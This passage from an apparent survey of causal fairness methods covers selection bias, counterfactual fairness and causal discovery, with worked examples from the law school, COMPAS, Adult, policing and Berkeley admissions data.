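This explanation is disputed. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites one later study that found no sex-specific genetic influence on participation in UK Biobank, and another that attributed many of the apparent differences there to measurement errors. Pirastu and colleagues had looked for such errors in 78 of the variants they measured directly, and 49 passed their strictest checks.

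### Counterfactuals for the people in a dataset

Fawkes and colleagues accept that birth sex is ignorable in the general population and ask whether it can still be ignorable in a dataset. They leave out race because they reject ignorability for it even without selection. As before, V stands for all variables other than X. A person who never went to college gets an empty value for college grades, so V is defined for everyone.

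Their Proposition 2 is about the usual class of models, in which the protected set is ancestrally closed and the background variables are independent. Such a model can give the right counterfactuals for the people in the dataset if and only if

V_x is independent of X given S = 1, for every x.

The condition is necessary because every model in this class implies ignorability in the data it describes. It is also sufficient because, if it holds, one can build a suitable model. The background variables in that model are each person's values of V under every setting of X, and X determines which of these values occurs.

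In the law school example, the condition implies that the men who applied would still have gone to college and taken the test had they been born female. Fawkes and colleagues doubt this, since society may discourage women from legal careers. The problem is obvious for the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone had they been women. In the numerical example, sex has no effect on ability, so 67% of the 600 male applicants would have had high ability as women. A model that assumes ignorability would imply that 80% would.

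Proposition 3 restates the condition in terms of selection. Let S_x′ be whether a person would be in the dataset if X were x′. For all values v that occur in group x, the following must hold:

P(S_x = 1 | v, x) / P(S = 1 | x) = P(S_x′ = 1 | v, x) / P(S = 1 | x′)

Each side of the condition compares a person's chance of selection with the average for a group. The proof applies Bayes' rule to ignorability in the dataset and cancels the terms that are equal because of ignorability in the population. The condition resembles counterfactual fairness for the selection process, except that it allows one group to have a lower overall selection rate.

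For a man with high ability, the ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, but it would be 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 if he were a woman, so the condition fails. The condition would hold if 20% of women with low ability applied instead of 10%. Women at each level of ability would then be half as likely to apply as men of the same ability, and two-thirds of the applicants of each sex would have high ability.

Such an exact balance is unlikely by chance. Fawkes and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses these models to justify one of three claims: that there was no selection, as in a census; that selection opened no path between X and V_x, as in a random sample; or that its effects balance exactly. They see no good argument for any of these in the law school data. Selection need not depend on sex directly, because selecting people by a test score that sex influences is enough. The people in the dataset also attended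 law school, so admissions officers had made a further selection among applicants.

### Comparing a dataset with the population

No probability exceeds 1, so Proposition 3 limits how likely anyone in group x can be to enter the dataset:

P(S = 1 | v, x) ≤ P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1 | x′)

The right-hand side equals

P(x | S = 1) · P(x′) / [P(x′ | S = 1) · P(x)]

which one can calculate from each group's share of the dataset and of the population. If some kind of person in group x has a higher chance of selection than this, no model in the usual class can be right. For women, Fawkes and colleagues obtain these limits:

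| Dataset | Share of women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 0.475 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 0.789 |
| German Credit, a set of bank customers | 31% | 0.421 |

(Their main table gives 0.753 for the law school data, but the calculation in their appendix gives 0.789.)

The Adult data include everyone in a census database who met certain conditions, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met all the conditions therefore had a probability of inclusion of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.475. This argument assumes that the people in the census database are representative of the population. For the other two datasets, Fawkes and colleagues calculate the limit but do not identify any women who exceed it.

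Staying below the limit is not evidence that a model is right. In the numerical example, the limit for women is 0.25/0.6 ≈ 0.42. Even among women with high ability, only 40% apply, so the check detects no problem although ignorability fails.

### Path-specific effects and later decisions

When no model in the usual class is right, the background variables depend on X within the dataset. The usual rules for reading independences from a diagram and the formulas for path-specific effects may then fail. Fawkes and colleagues point to two studies, by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser, that estimated such effects in the Adult data. The estimates by Zhang, Wu and Wu have the same problem, because their method also assumes independent background variables.

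The Berkeley admissions data cover only people who applied. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) adds that the public version contains only the six largest of 85 departments. It finds the data compatible with a class of causal models, and argues that selection would not change this conclusion because it only makes the class larger. This reasoning can support a finding that the data are compatible with fairness, but it does not help estimate the size of an effect.

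One could instead read the counterfactual as a change of sex at the moment of application. Fawkes and colleagues object that this would leave grades and test scores unchanged, since they came earlier, whereas the usual models change them.

For some questions, though, a late change is the right one to consider. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* examines prosecutors who read police reports on arrested people and decide whether to charge them. Police may have discriminated in making the arrests, but they made them before the prosecutor learned anyone's race. The researchers therefore imagine changing only the race that appears in the report. With X now standing for race as the prosecutor perceives it, they need

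Y_x to be independent of X given V and S = 1.

This assumption, called subset ignorability, would fail if, for example, prosecutors also saw witness statements that the analyst lacks, and these statements were more common in cases against white people. If it holds, comparing similar cases reveals discrimination by prosecutors even when the arrests were discriminatory, but it does not measure the harm done by the arrests.

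### The disability example

The dispute over disabled law school applicants is also about selection. Fawkes and colleagues object that ignorability makes exceptional applicants look average. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor ranks these applicants at least as high as others with the same grade.

A numerical example shows that both are partly right. Suppose talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a person's grade equals their talent, minus 20 points if they are disabled. Only people with a grade of at least 60 apply. Disabled applicants then have talents from 80 to 100, so their average grade without the disability would have been 90. If ignorability held among applicants, that average would be 80, the same as for the other applicants.

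Let the predictor score each applicant by the average of their grades with and without the disability. A model that assumes ignorability among applicants might match people by their rank within each group. The scores would be:

| Applicant | Correct score | Score from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled, grade 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Not disabled, grade 70 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Not disabled, grade 84 | 74 | 78 |

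Silva is right about applicants with equal grades. But the model wrongly ranks the disabled applicant below the one with a grade of 84, because it underestimates how much the disability lowered their grade.

Silva otherwise agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection is extremely important, and would go further. The way people enter the data can change between training a predictor and using it, which can make its predictions worse even when fairness is not a concern.

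### Selection and group criteria

In the numerical example, predicting success from ability alone is counterfactually fair because sex does not influence ability. A predictor that predicts success for everyone with high ability will select 80% of female applicants and 67% of male applicants, which violates demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove that all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity in a dataset only if ignorability holds in that dataset.

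Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in three settings. Ŷ is the prediction:

| Setting | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| X affects errors in the recorded outcome | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity: Ŷ is independent of X |
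| X and the outcome affect selection | Wealthier people and people with a disease are more likely to have a lab test | Equalized odds: Ŷ is independent of X given Y |
| X and the predictors affect selection | Group and finances affect who uses a bank | Calibration: Y is independent of X given Ŷ |

A counterfactually fair predictor uses only factors that the sensitive attribute, here sex, does not influence, such as ability. When ability affects selection, it becomes associated with sex among the applicants, but sex adds no information about the outcome once ability is known, so the prediction is calibrated. When the outcome affects selection instead, ability and sex are associated only through the outcome, so they are independent among people with the same outcome.

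Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute. In each setting, the fair predictor violated the matching criterion by less than 0.005 and the other two criteria by 0.08 to 0.82. When the outcome affected selection, the fair predictor was also slightly more accurate than an ordinary one on data without selection (86.6% against 85.7%).

These results require that the attribute X be exogenous and that the predictors it influences give no further information about the outcome Y once one knows X and the other predictors. Anthis and Veitch call the resulting association between X and Y "purely spurious", although no common cause produces it.

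### Why adjusting for common causes is not enough

Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, represent selection with a double-headed arrow instead of drawing S. The arrow can stand for a hidden common cause, selection or both. In the applicant data, it connects sex and ability. The standard fairness model has the same kind of arrow between X and Z, so an analyst can treat ability as Z and adjust for it. The whole 8-point gap then correctly appears as a spurious effect.

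But ability is not a common cause of sex and admission, since nothing in the example causes sex, so an analyst who adjusted only for common causes would leave it out. If the records did not include ability, adjusting for other variables would not generally remove the gap.

Adjustment can also fail when the outcome affects selection. Suppose half of the men and half of the women at every income level repay a loan, but the bank has lost the files of half the women who repaid. Only a third of the women in its records will have repaid, whatever their income.

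Even a correct adjustment may describe only the people selected. Chen and colleagues distinguish between changing X for people already selected and changing X for everyone before selection. The school would admit 52% of the 850 actual applicants whether they were all men or all women. If X were changed before selection, different people would apply, and the school would admit 50% of applicants if everyone in the population were a man and 58% if everyone were a woman.

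The relevant answer depends on the population one wants to treat fairly. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found selection bias in 85% of 14 datasets used to test fairness methods. They describe a firm that women know not to apply to because it has discriminated in the past. Its hiring may look fair among its applicants alone.

### Information that can repair selection

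An analyst who knows how likely each kind of person is to apply can undo the selection by weighting. Dividing the 400 male applicants with high ability by their application rate of 0.8 gives the original 500, and doing the same for the other groups makes sex and ability independent again. This works only if the analyst has recorded everything that affects selection and every kind of person has some chance of being selected.

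Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, give a general condition for recovering an average effect in the whole population. If two models that the analyst considers possible imply different effects, they must also imply different data among the people selected. This condition is easier to satisfy when the analyst knows the population's distribution of characteristics such as age or income. Assumptions about the mathematical form of the distributions can also help, because they let the analyst extrapolate from the observed part. The researchers assume no hidden confounding, so their result does not solve the problem of unmeasured common causes.

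Police records of stops can hide a disparity in the use of force because they omit people whom officers encounter but don't stop. Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with minority civilians and 1,000 otherwise identical encounters with white civilians. They stop all the minority civilians and use force against 120, but stop only 500 of the white civilians and use force against 60. Officers use force in 12% of recorded stops for both groups, but in 12% of all encounters with minority civilians and 6% of all encounters with white civilians.

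To find this difference, a researcher needs to know how many encounters did not lead to a stop. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) emphasises mobility data, which show where people travel, as a source of outside information. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) shows how to find the average effect of perceived race on violence among drivers whom police would stop if they perceived them as minority. A researcher can divide the total effect over all encounters by the share of encounters that involve such drivers, provided police would not stop anyone only because they perceived them as white.

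Without such data, researchers can vary their assumptions. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, apply this approach to New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. They first assume some level of discrimination in stops and account for the missing encounters with white civilians. They then ask how much the chance of meeting a minority civilian would have to vary between encounters to explain the remaining disparity. Because their unit is the encounter, the civilian's race has causes, such as where an officer chooses to patrol. Officers who use force more readily may also patrol areas with more minority residents.

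At plausible levels of discrimination in stops, Leavitt and colleagues find a large racial disparity in the use of force. But small differences in whom officers meet could explain this disparity without any discrimination in force. Census data do not rule out these differences, because racial makeup varies enough within most patrol areas to allow them.

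## Testing the assumption and learning the diagram from data

An auditor who doubts that religion has no parents cannot settle the question from the firm's records. Among the 1,000 applicants, 20% of those with high education and 80% of those with low education are believers. One can write the distribution of these records in two ways:

Education influences religion: P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

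Religion influences education: P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The first two factors multiply to P(x, z) in both lines. For example, highly educated believers are 10% of applicants, which is a fifth of the half with high education and also a fifth of the half who believe. The records therefore fit a diagram with a spurious effect of −0.24 exactly as well as one with an indirect effect of −0.24, and records of more applicants would not change this.

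Zheng, Liu and He (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge*, give the general rule, which dates to Verma and Pearl (1990). Two diagrams without hidden causes imply the same independences if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows into the same variable, A → C ← B, where A and B are not linked. If X, Y and Z are all linked to each other, no v-structure is possible, so all six ways of drawing the arrows without a cycle fit the data equally well. If we know that the decision Y comes last, only two remain, one with X → Z and one with Z → X.

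Choosing between these requires outside knowledge, and even time order is little help with religion and education, which develop over the same years. Assuming a mathematical form for the relations can sometimes help. Binkytė and colleagues simulated 100,000 records from a model with six variables and seven arrows. The algorithms PC, FCI and GES directed four of the arrows correctly and left three links undirected, and more records would not have changed this. LiNGAM, which assumes linear relations and noise that is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), found all seven arrows when the noise was uniform but made mistakes when it was Gaussian. The researchers could not use LiNGAM on the COMPAS or Adult data, which mix categories with numbers.

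### What data can refute

Sometimes the records do contain evidence against the assumption. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants grew up in a religious region, half have high education, and the two are independent. Both influence belief:

| | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|
| Religious region | 225 of 250 believe | 125 of 250 believe |
| Secular region | 125 of 250 believe | 25 of 250 believe |

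Half of the applicants from each region have low education. Among believers, the share is 64% for the religious region (225 of 350) and 83% for the secular one (125 of 150). Believers from the secular region did not get their faith from their surroundings, so they are more likely to have low education, which also favours belief.

If religion had no parents, it would have to influence both region and education, and these would then be associated among all applicants. They are not, so both arrows must point into religion. This pattern, called a v-structure, refutes the no-parents assumption if there are no hidden causes and no selection. If there are hidden causes, religion might have no recorded parent, because an unrecorded strict upbringing could explain its link with education, but religion would still not be exogenous. Selection can also make the pattern misleading by creating or canceling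 associations among the people in a dataset.

The test often cannot be applied. There is no v-structure to find if the records contain only one cause of X, or if all its causes are linked to one another, as parents' religion, region and education probably are in most societies.

An association between X and something X cannot influence is also evidence about the assumption. For example, adult religion cannot affect where someone was born, so if believers and non-believers tend to have different birthplaces, then either birthplace influences religion, the two share a cause, or the way people were selected into the data has linked them. For sex at birth, selection is often the most plausible explanation, as with the gene variants whose frequencies differ between male and female research volunteers.

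Algorithms that learn diagrams sometimes draw arrows into a protected attribute, but analysts seldom believe them. Binkytė and colleagues ran FCI on the COMPAS data and obtained a diagram in which age and sex both influence race. PC and GES, run on the same data, ruled out this combination because it would create a v-structure that they had not found. Maasch and colleagues found that PC drew arrows from weight and height to sex in data on liver transplants. Such arrows are far more likely to come from a faulty independence test or selection than from a real cause of sex or race.

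### How the assumption settles undirected links

Researchers summarise a set of equivalent diagrams in one partly directed diagram. This diagram shows an edge as an arrow if the edge has the same direction in every diagram in the set, and as a plain line if it does not. A variable is a definite descendant of X if it descends from X in all the diagrams in the set, a definite non-descendant if it descends from X in none of them, and a possible descendant if it does so in only some.

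Zheng and colleagues give an example in which X is linked to A and B, each of which influences Y. A and B have no link to each other, and X has no direct arrow to Y. One could think of a firm that ignores religion but considers education (A) and address (B). The data fit three diagrams:

| Links at X | Role of A | Role of B |
|---|---|---|
| A → X → B | Common cause | Mediator |
| A ← X ← B | Mediator | Common cause |
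| A ← X → B | Mediator | Mediator |

X influences Y in all three diagrams, so Y is a definite descendant of X, but A and B are only possible descendants. If we assume that X has no parents, only the last diagram remains.

This works in general. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* proves that if X is a root node, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of X. The proof considers a supposed possible descendant V:

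1. Some path leads from X to V with no arrow pointing backwards, though some of its links may be undirected. One can choose a path on which no variable has a link to the next variable but one.
2. The first link must be an arrow out of X, since X has no parents.
3. If the next link were undirected, the path would begin X → A – B, with no link between X and B. An arrow from B to A would create a v-structure, which would already have shown in the data. The link must therefore be A → B.
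4. The same argument directs every later link. The path is then causal throughout, and V is a definite descendant.

A predictor that uses only non-descendants of the sensitive attribute X is counterfactually fair. An analyst who assumes that X has no parents can identify all the non-descendants without knowing the full diagram. In simulations with ten variables, a predictor that used every true non-descendant had an error of 1.065, while one limited to definite non-descendants had an error of 1.137. Knowing the directions of the remaining edges would remove this difference.

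The researchers also used records of 395 students to predict mathematics grades, with sex as the protected attribute. They learned a partly directed diagram with GES and then assumed that sex has no parents. The descendants of sex were study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. They measured unfairness by how much a student's predicted grade would change, on average, if the student's sex were different:

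| Attributes the predictor uses | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.761 | 3.490 |
| All except sex | 0.250 | 3.482 |
| Non-descendants of sex only | 0 | 3.509 |

Leaving out only sex does not make the predictor fair, because sex still influences the predictions through study time and the other descendants. The differences in error are negligible because the errors varied by about 0.3 between runs.

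The zero in the last row is not independent evidence that the method works. Nobody can observe the same student with a different sex, so the researchers generated counterfactual students from a diagram in which sex has no parents. They had used the same assumption to choose the attributes, so unfairness had to be zero. A better test is their simulation with known diagrams, in which GES had to learn the structure from data. With ten variables, the strict method's unfairness was 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a predictor that used everything. It was above zero because mistakes in the learned diagram had led the method to use some descendants of X.

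### When the assumption is false

Suppose the true diagram is Z → X → V, where education (Z) influences religion (X) and religion influences the applicant's address (V). Education and address are then independent among people of the same religion. The data fit Z ← X → V equally well, and an analyst who assumes that religion has no parents will choose that diagram. Education then counts as an effect of religion, so the analyst must exclude it from the predictor along with the address.

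The predictor remains counterfactually fair, but it leaves out education, which it could have used. In the lawsuit, education is the only information the firm needs.

Dropping the assumption would not be enough to rule out education as a descendant of religion (X), because education and V would then both be possible descendants. The analyst needs to know that education influences religion. Knowing this also fixes the direction of the other link as X → V, since V → X would create a v-structure at X.

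Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for all diagrams of this kind in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*. Every other variable is a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of X if and only if no undirected link remains at X, whichever way the arrows there point. The no-parents assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary for classifying every variable this way.

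They also offer an alternative to discarding descendants. Their criterion, interventional fairness, requires a prediction to have the same distribution whether one sets X to x1 or x0. The analyst may hold certain "admissible" attributes fixed, such as physical strength when a construction company hires. The predictor can use all variables, and training minimises

prediction error + λ · |difference between the predictions under x1 and x0|

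where a larger λ gives fairness more weight.

The new method helps when the sensitive attribute influences nearly every other variable. In a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, with age as the sensitive attribute, every other variable in the diagram was a descendant of age. A predictor restricted to non-descendants would have had no variables to use, but the new method could still trade some accuracy for fairness.

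The penalty can again be computed only if no undirected link remains at X or at an admissible attribute. If one does, Zuo and colleagues suggest listing every valid way to direct these links and averaging the unfairness over the resulting diagrams. For the hiring firm, this would give Z → X and X → Z equal weight, even if everything known about education and religion favoured one of them. Both papers also assume no hidden common causes and no selection, so a fully directed diagram can still be wrong if either assumption fails.

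### Learned diagrams that disagree

Reversing one link changed the conclusion about COMPAS, even though a single algorithm treats the two diagrams as equivalent. Different algorithms can also differ in which variables they link.

In the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues obtained a direct arrow from race to violent reoffending with PC and FCI, but not with GES or the Suppes-Bayes network of Bonchi and colleagues. In the Adult data, only the Suppes-Bayes network had a direct arrow from sex to income. Binkytė and colleagues regard a direct effect as always discriminatory, so the choice of algorithm can determine whether they find direct discrimination.

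When an algorithm left links undirected, they calculated each effect for every permitted combination of directions and reported the range. Reporting the range is more honest than choosing one diagram arbitrarily, but the range from one algorithm can exclude the results from another. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applies a similar idea to advice about training fair models, such as whether to drop non-sensitive attributes. It learns diagrams from the Adult data, generates data from them, and checks whether the advice gives consistent results on equivalent and slightly altered diagrams.

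Expert knowledge does not always resolve the disagreement. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared four algorithms with an expert's diagram for 299 heart failure patients. The expert had drawn 27 links:

| Algorithm | Expert's links found | Other links drawn |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
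| LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

The researchers then used both the expert's diagram and FCI's to divide the effect of gender on death. The direct effect was −6.9% with the expert's diagram and 3.2% with FCI's, and the indirect effect changed from −4.5% to 5.0%. Ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both diagrams, but every other covariate moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect in FCI's.

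The changes of sign may be noise, because the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects exceeded 39 percentage points under the expert's diagram. The reclassification of the covariates matters more because it determines which influences on death an auditor would attribute to gender. The expert's diagram is not a secure standard either, because it relied on one person and the medical literature, and it contained cycles, which none of the four algorithms allows.

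### Testing only the direct arrow

To find direct discrimination, an auditor needs to know only whether X is a parent of Y. Maasch and colleagues designed LD3, short for "local discovery for direct discrimination", to answer this without learning the whole diagram. It works as follows:

1. Discard variables that are independent of both X and Y, and variables whose association with Y disappears among people with the same X.
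2. Set aside variables that are independent of X overall but associated with it among people with the same outcome. These may influence Y separately from X.
3. Test whether each remaining variable is still associated with Y when X and all the other candidates are held fixed. If it is, it is a parent of Y. Then test the variables set aside in the same way.
4. Test whether X and Y are independent among people who have the same values of the parents found among the remaining variables. If they are not, X is also a parent of Y.

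For the firm that hires by education alone, LD3 would identify education as a parent of the decision and find no direct discrimination, whichever way the arrow between education and religion points. LD3 therefore allows X to have parents. But it cannot distinguish common causes from mediators, so it cannot separate spurious from indirect discrimination.

Two conditions replace the no-parents assumption. The outcome must have no effects among the recorded variables, which is easy to ensure if the decision comes last. The records must also contain every parent of the outcome. They may omit other causes, such as one that influences both education and religion but does not directly influence hiring.

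The number of tests LD3 runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. On the transplant data, PC took between 2,295 and 5,870 times as long as LD3.

The researchers first applied LD3 to 6,150 black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. LD3 identified both race and juvenile delinquency as parents of the risk score at all three significance levels they tried. The developer says the tool considers juvenile delinquency, but PC and another local method, LDECC, never identified it as a parent. With LD3, the estimated direct effect of race on actual reoffending within two years was not significant (p-values from 0.68 to 0.87). With the other two methods, it was sometimes highly significant and sometimes not significant.

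The finding that race directly affects the risk score depends on the data including all of the score's inputs. The developer mentions factors beyond criminal history and juvenile delinquency. If one of them is missing from the data and differs between black and white defendants, race will look like a direct cause. The algorithm for partial identification led to the opposite conclusion for COMPAS, since its diagram had no causal path from race to the score.

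The transplant data cover 21,101 adult patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. LD3 found that sex was a parent of receiving a liver in both periods, and the estimated direct effect was significant (p < 0.005). It also identified other parents, including age, region and an initial score for liver disease severity, all of which the allocation policy uses. PC and LDECC also found a direct effect of sex, but most of their results omitted some of these criteria. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and an unrecorded medical difference between women and men could again explain them.

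### The Berkeley admissions data

The condition that the data include all parents of the outcome is doubtful for university admissions, because an applicant's skills affect admission but may not be recorded. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within departments and found no pattern of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal objected that this comparison can mislead if something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and admission.

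*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such a hidden cause of both department and admission, and skills that matter in a particular department would be another example. The paper still assumes that nothing in the model causes sex and that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission. Its model is therefore almost the reverse of the basic standard fairness model, which permits a hidden cause between the sensitive attribute X and the confounders Z but none between the mediator and the outcome.

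With a hidden cause of this kind, men and women in the same department may have different admission rates even if the university ignores sex. The researchers therefore use inequalities that Pearl derived for instrumental variables. For every department w:

P(w, admitted | men) + P(w, rejected | women) ≤ 1

P(w, rejected | men) + P(w, admitted | women) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose the university ignores sex. The result of applying to department w then depends only on an applicant's background, meaning all the hidden factors in the model. Men who apply to w and get in have backgrounds that w accepts, and women who apply to w and are rejected have backgrounds that w rejects, so no background can be in both groups. Men and women have the same distribution of backgrounds because sex is exogenous. The share of men who apply to w and get in, plus the share of women who apply to w and are rejected, therefore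 cannot exceed 1.

If 60% of all men applied to one department and were admitted, while 50% of all women applied there and were rejected, the sum would be 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. Sex would then have to influence admission directly, provided it is exogenous. A hidden cause linking sex to admission could also explain the violation.

The researchers tested the inequalities on the public data for six departments. They started with a flat prior over all possible distributions, updated it with the data, and drew a million distributions from the posterior. None violated the inequalities. They concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data. They proved that whenever the inequalities hold, at least one model without a direct effect of sex fits the data, but models with a direct effect may fit too.

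The test had no chance of finding discrimination here. None of the six departments received as much as a third of the applications from either sex, so the sums could not exceed two-thirds, whatever the university did. The same problem affects the bounds on the direct effect, which the paper gives for each department as

lower bound = P(w, admitted | women) + P(w, rejected | men) − 1

upper bound = 1 − P(w, rejected | women) − P(w, admitted | men)

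The effect must lie between −1 and 1. Even with the data, the interval for every department is more than 1.3 wide and includes zero.
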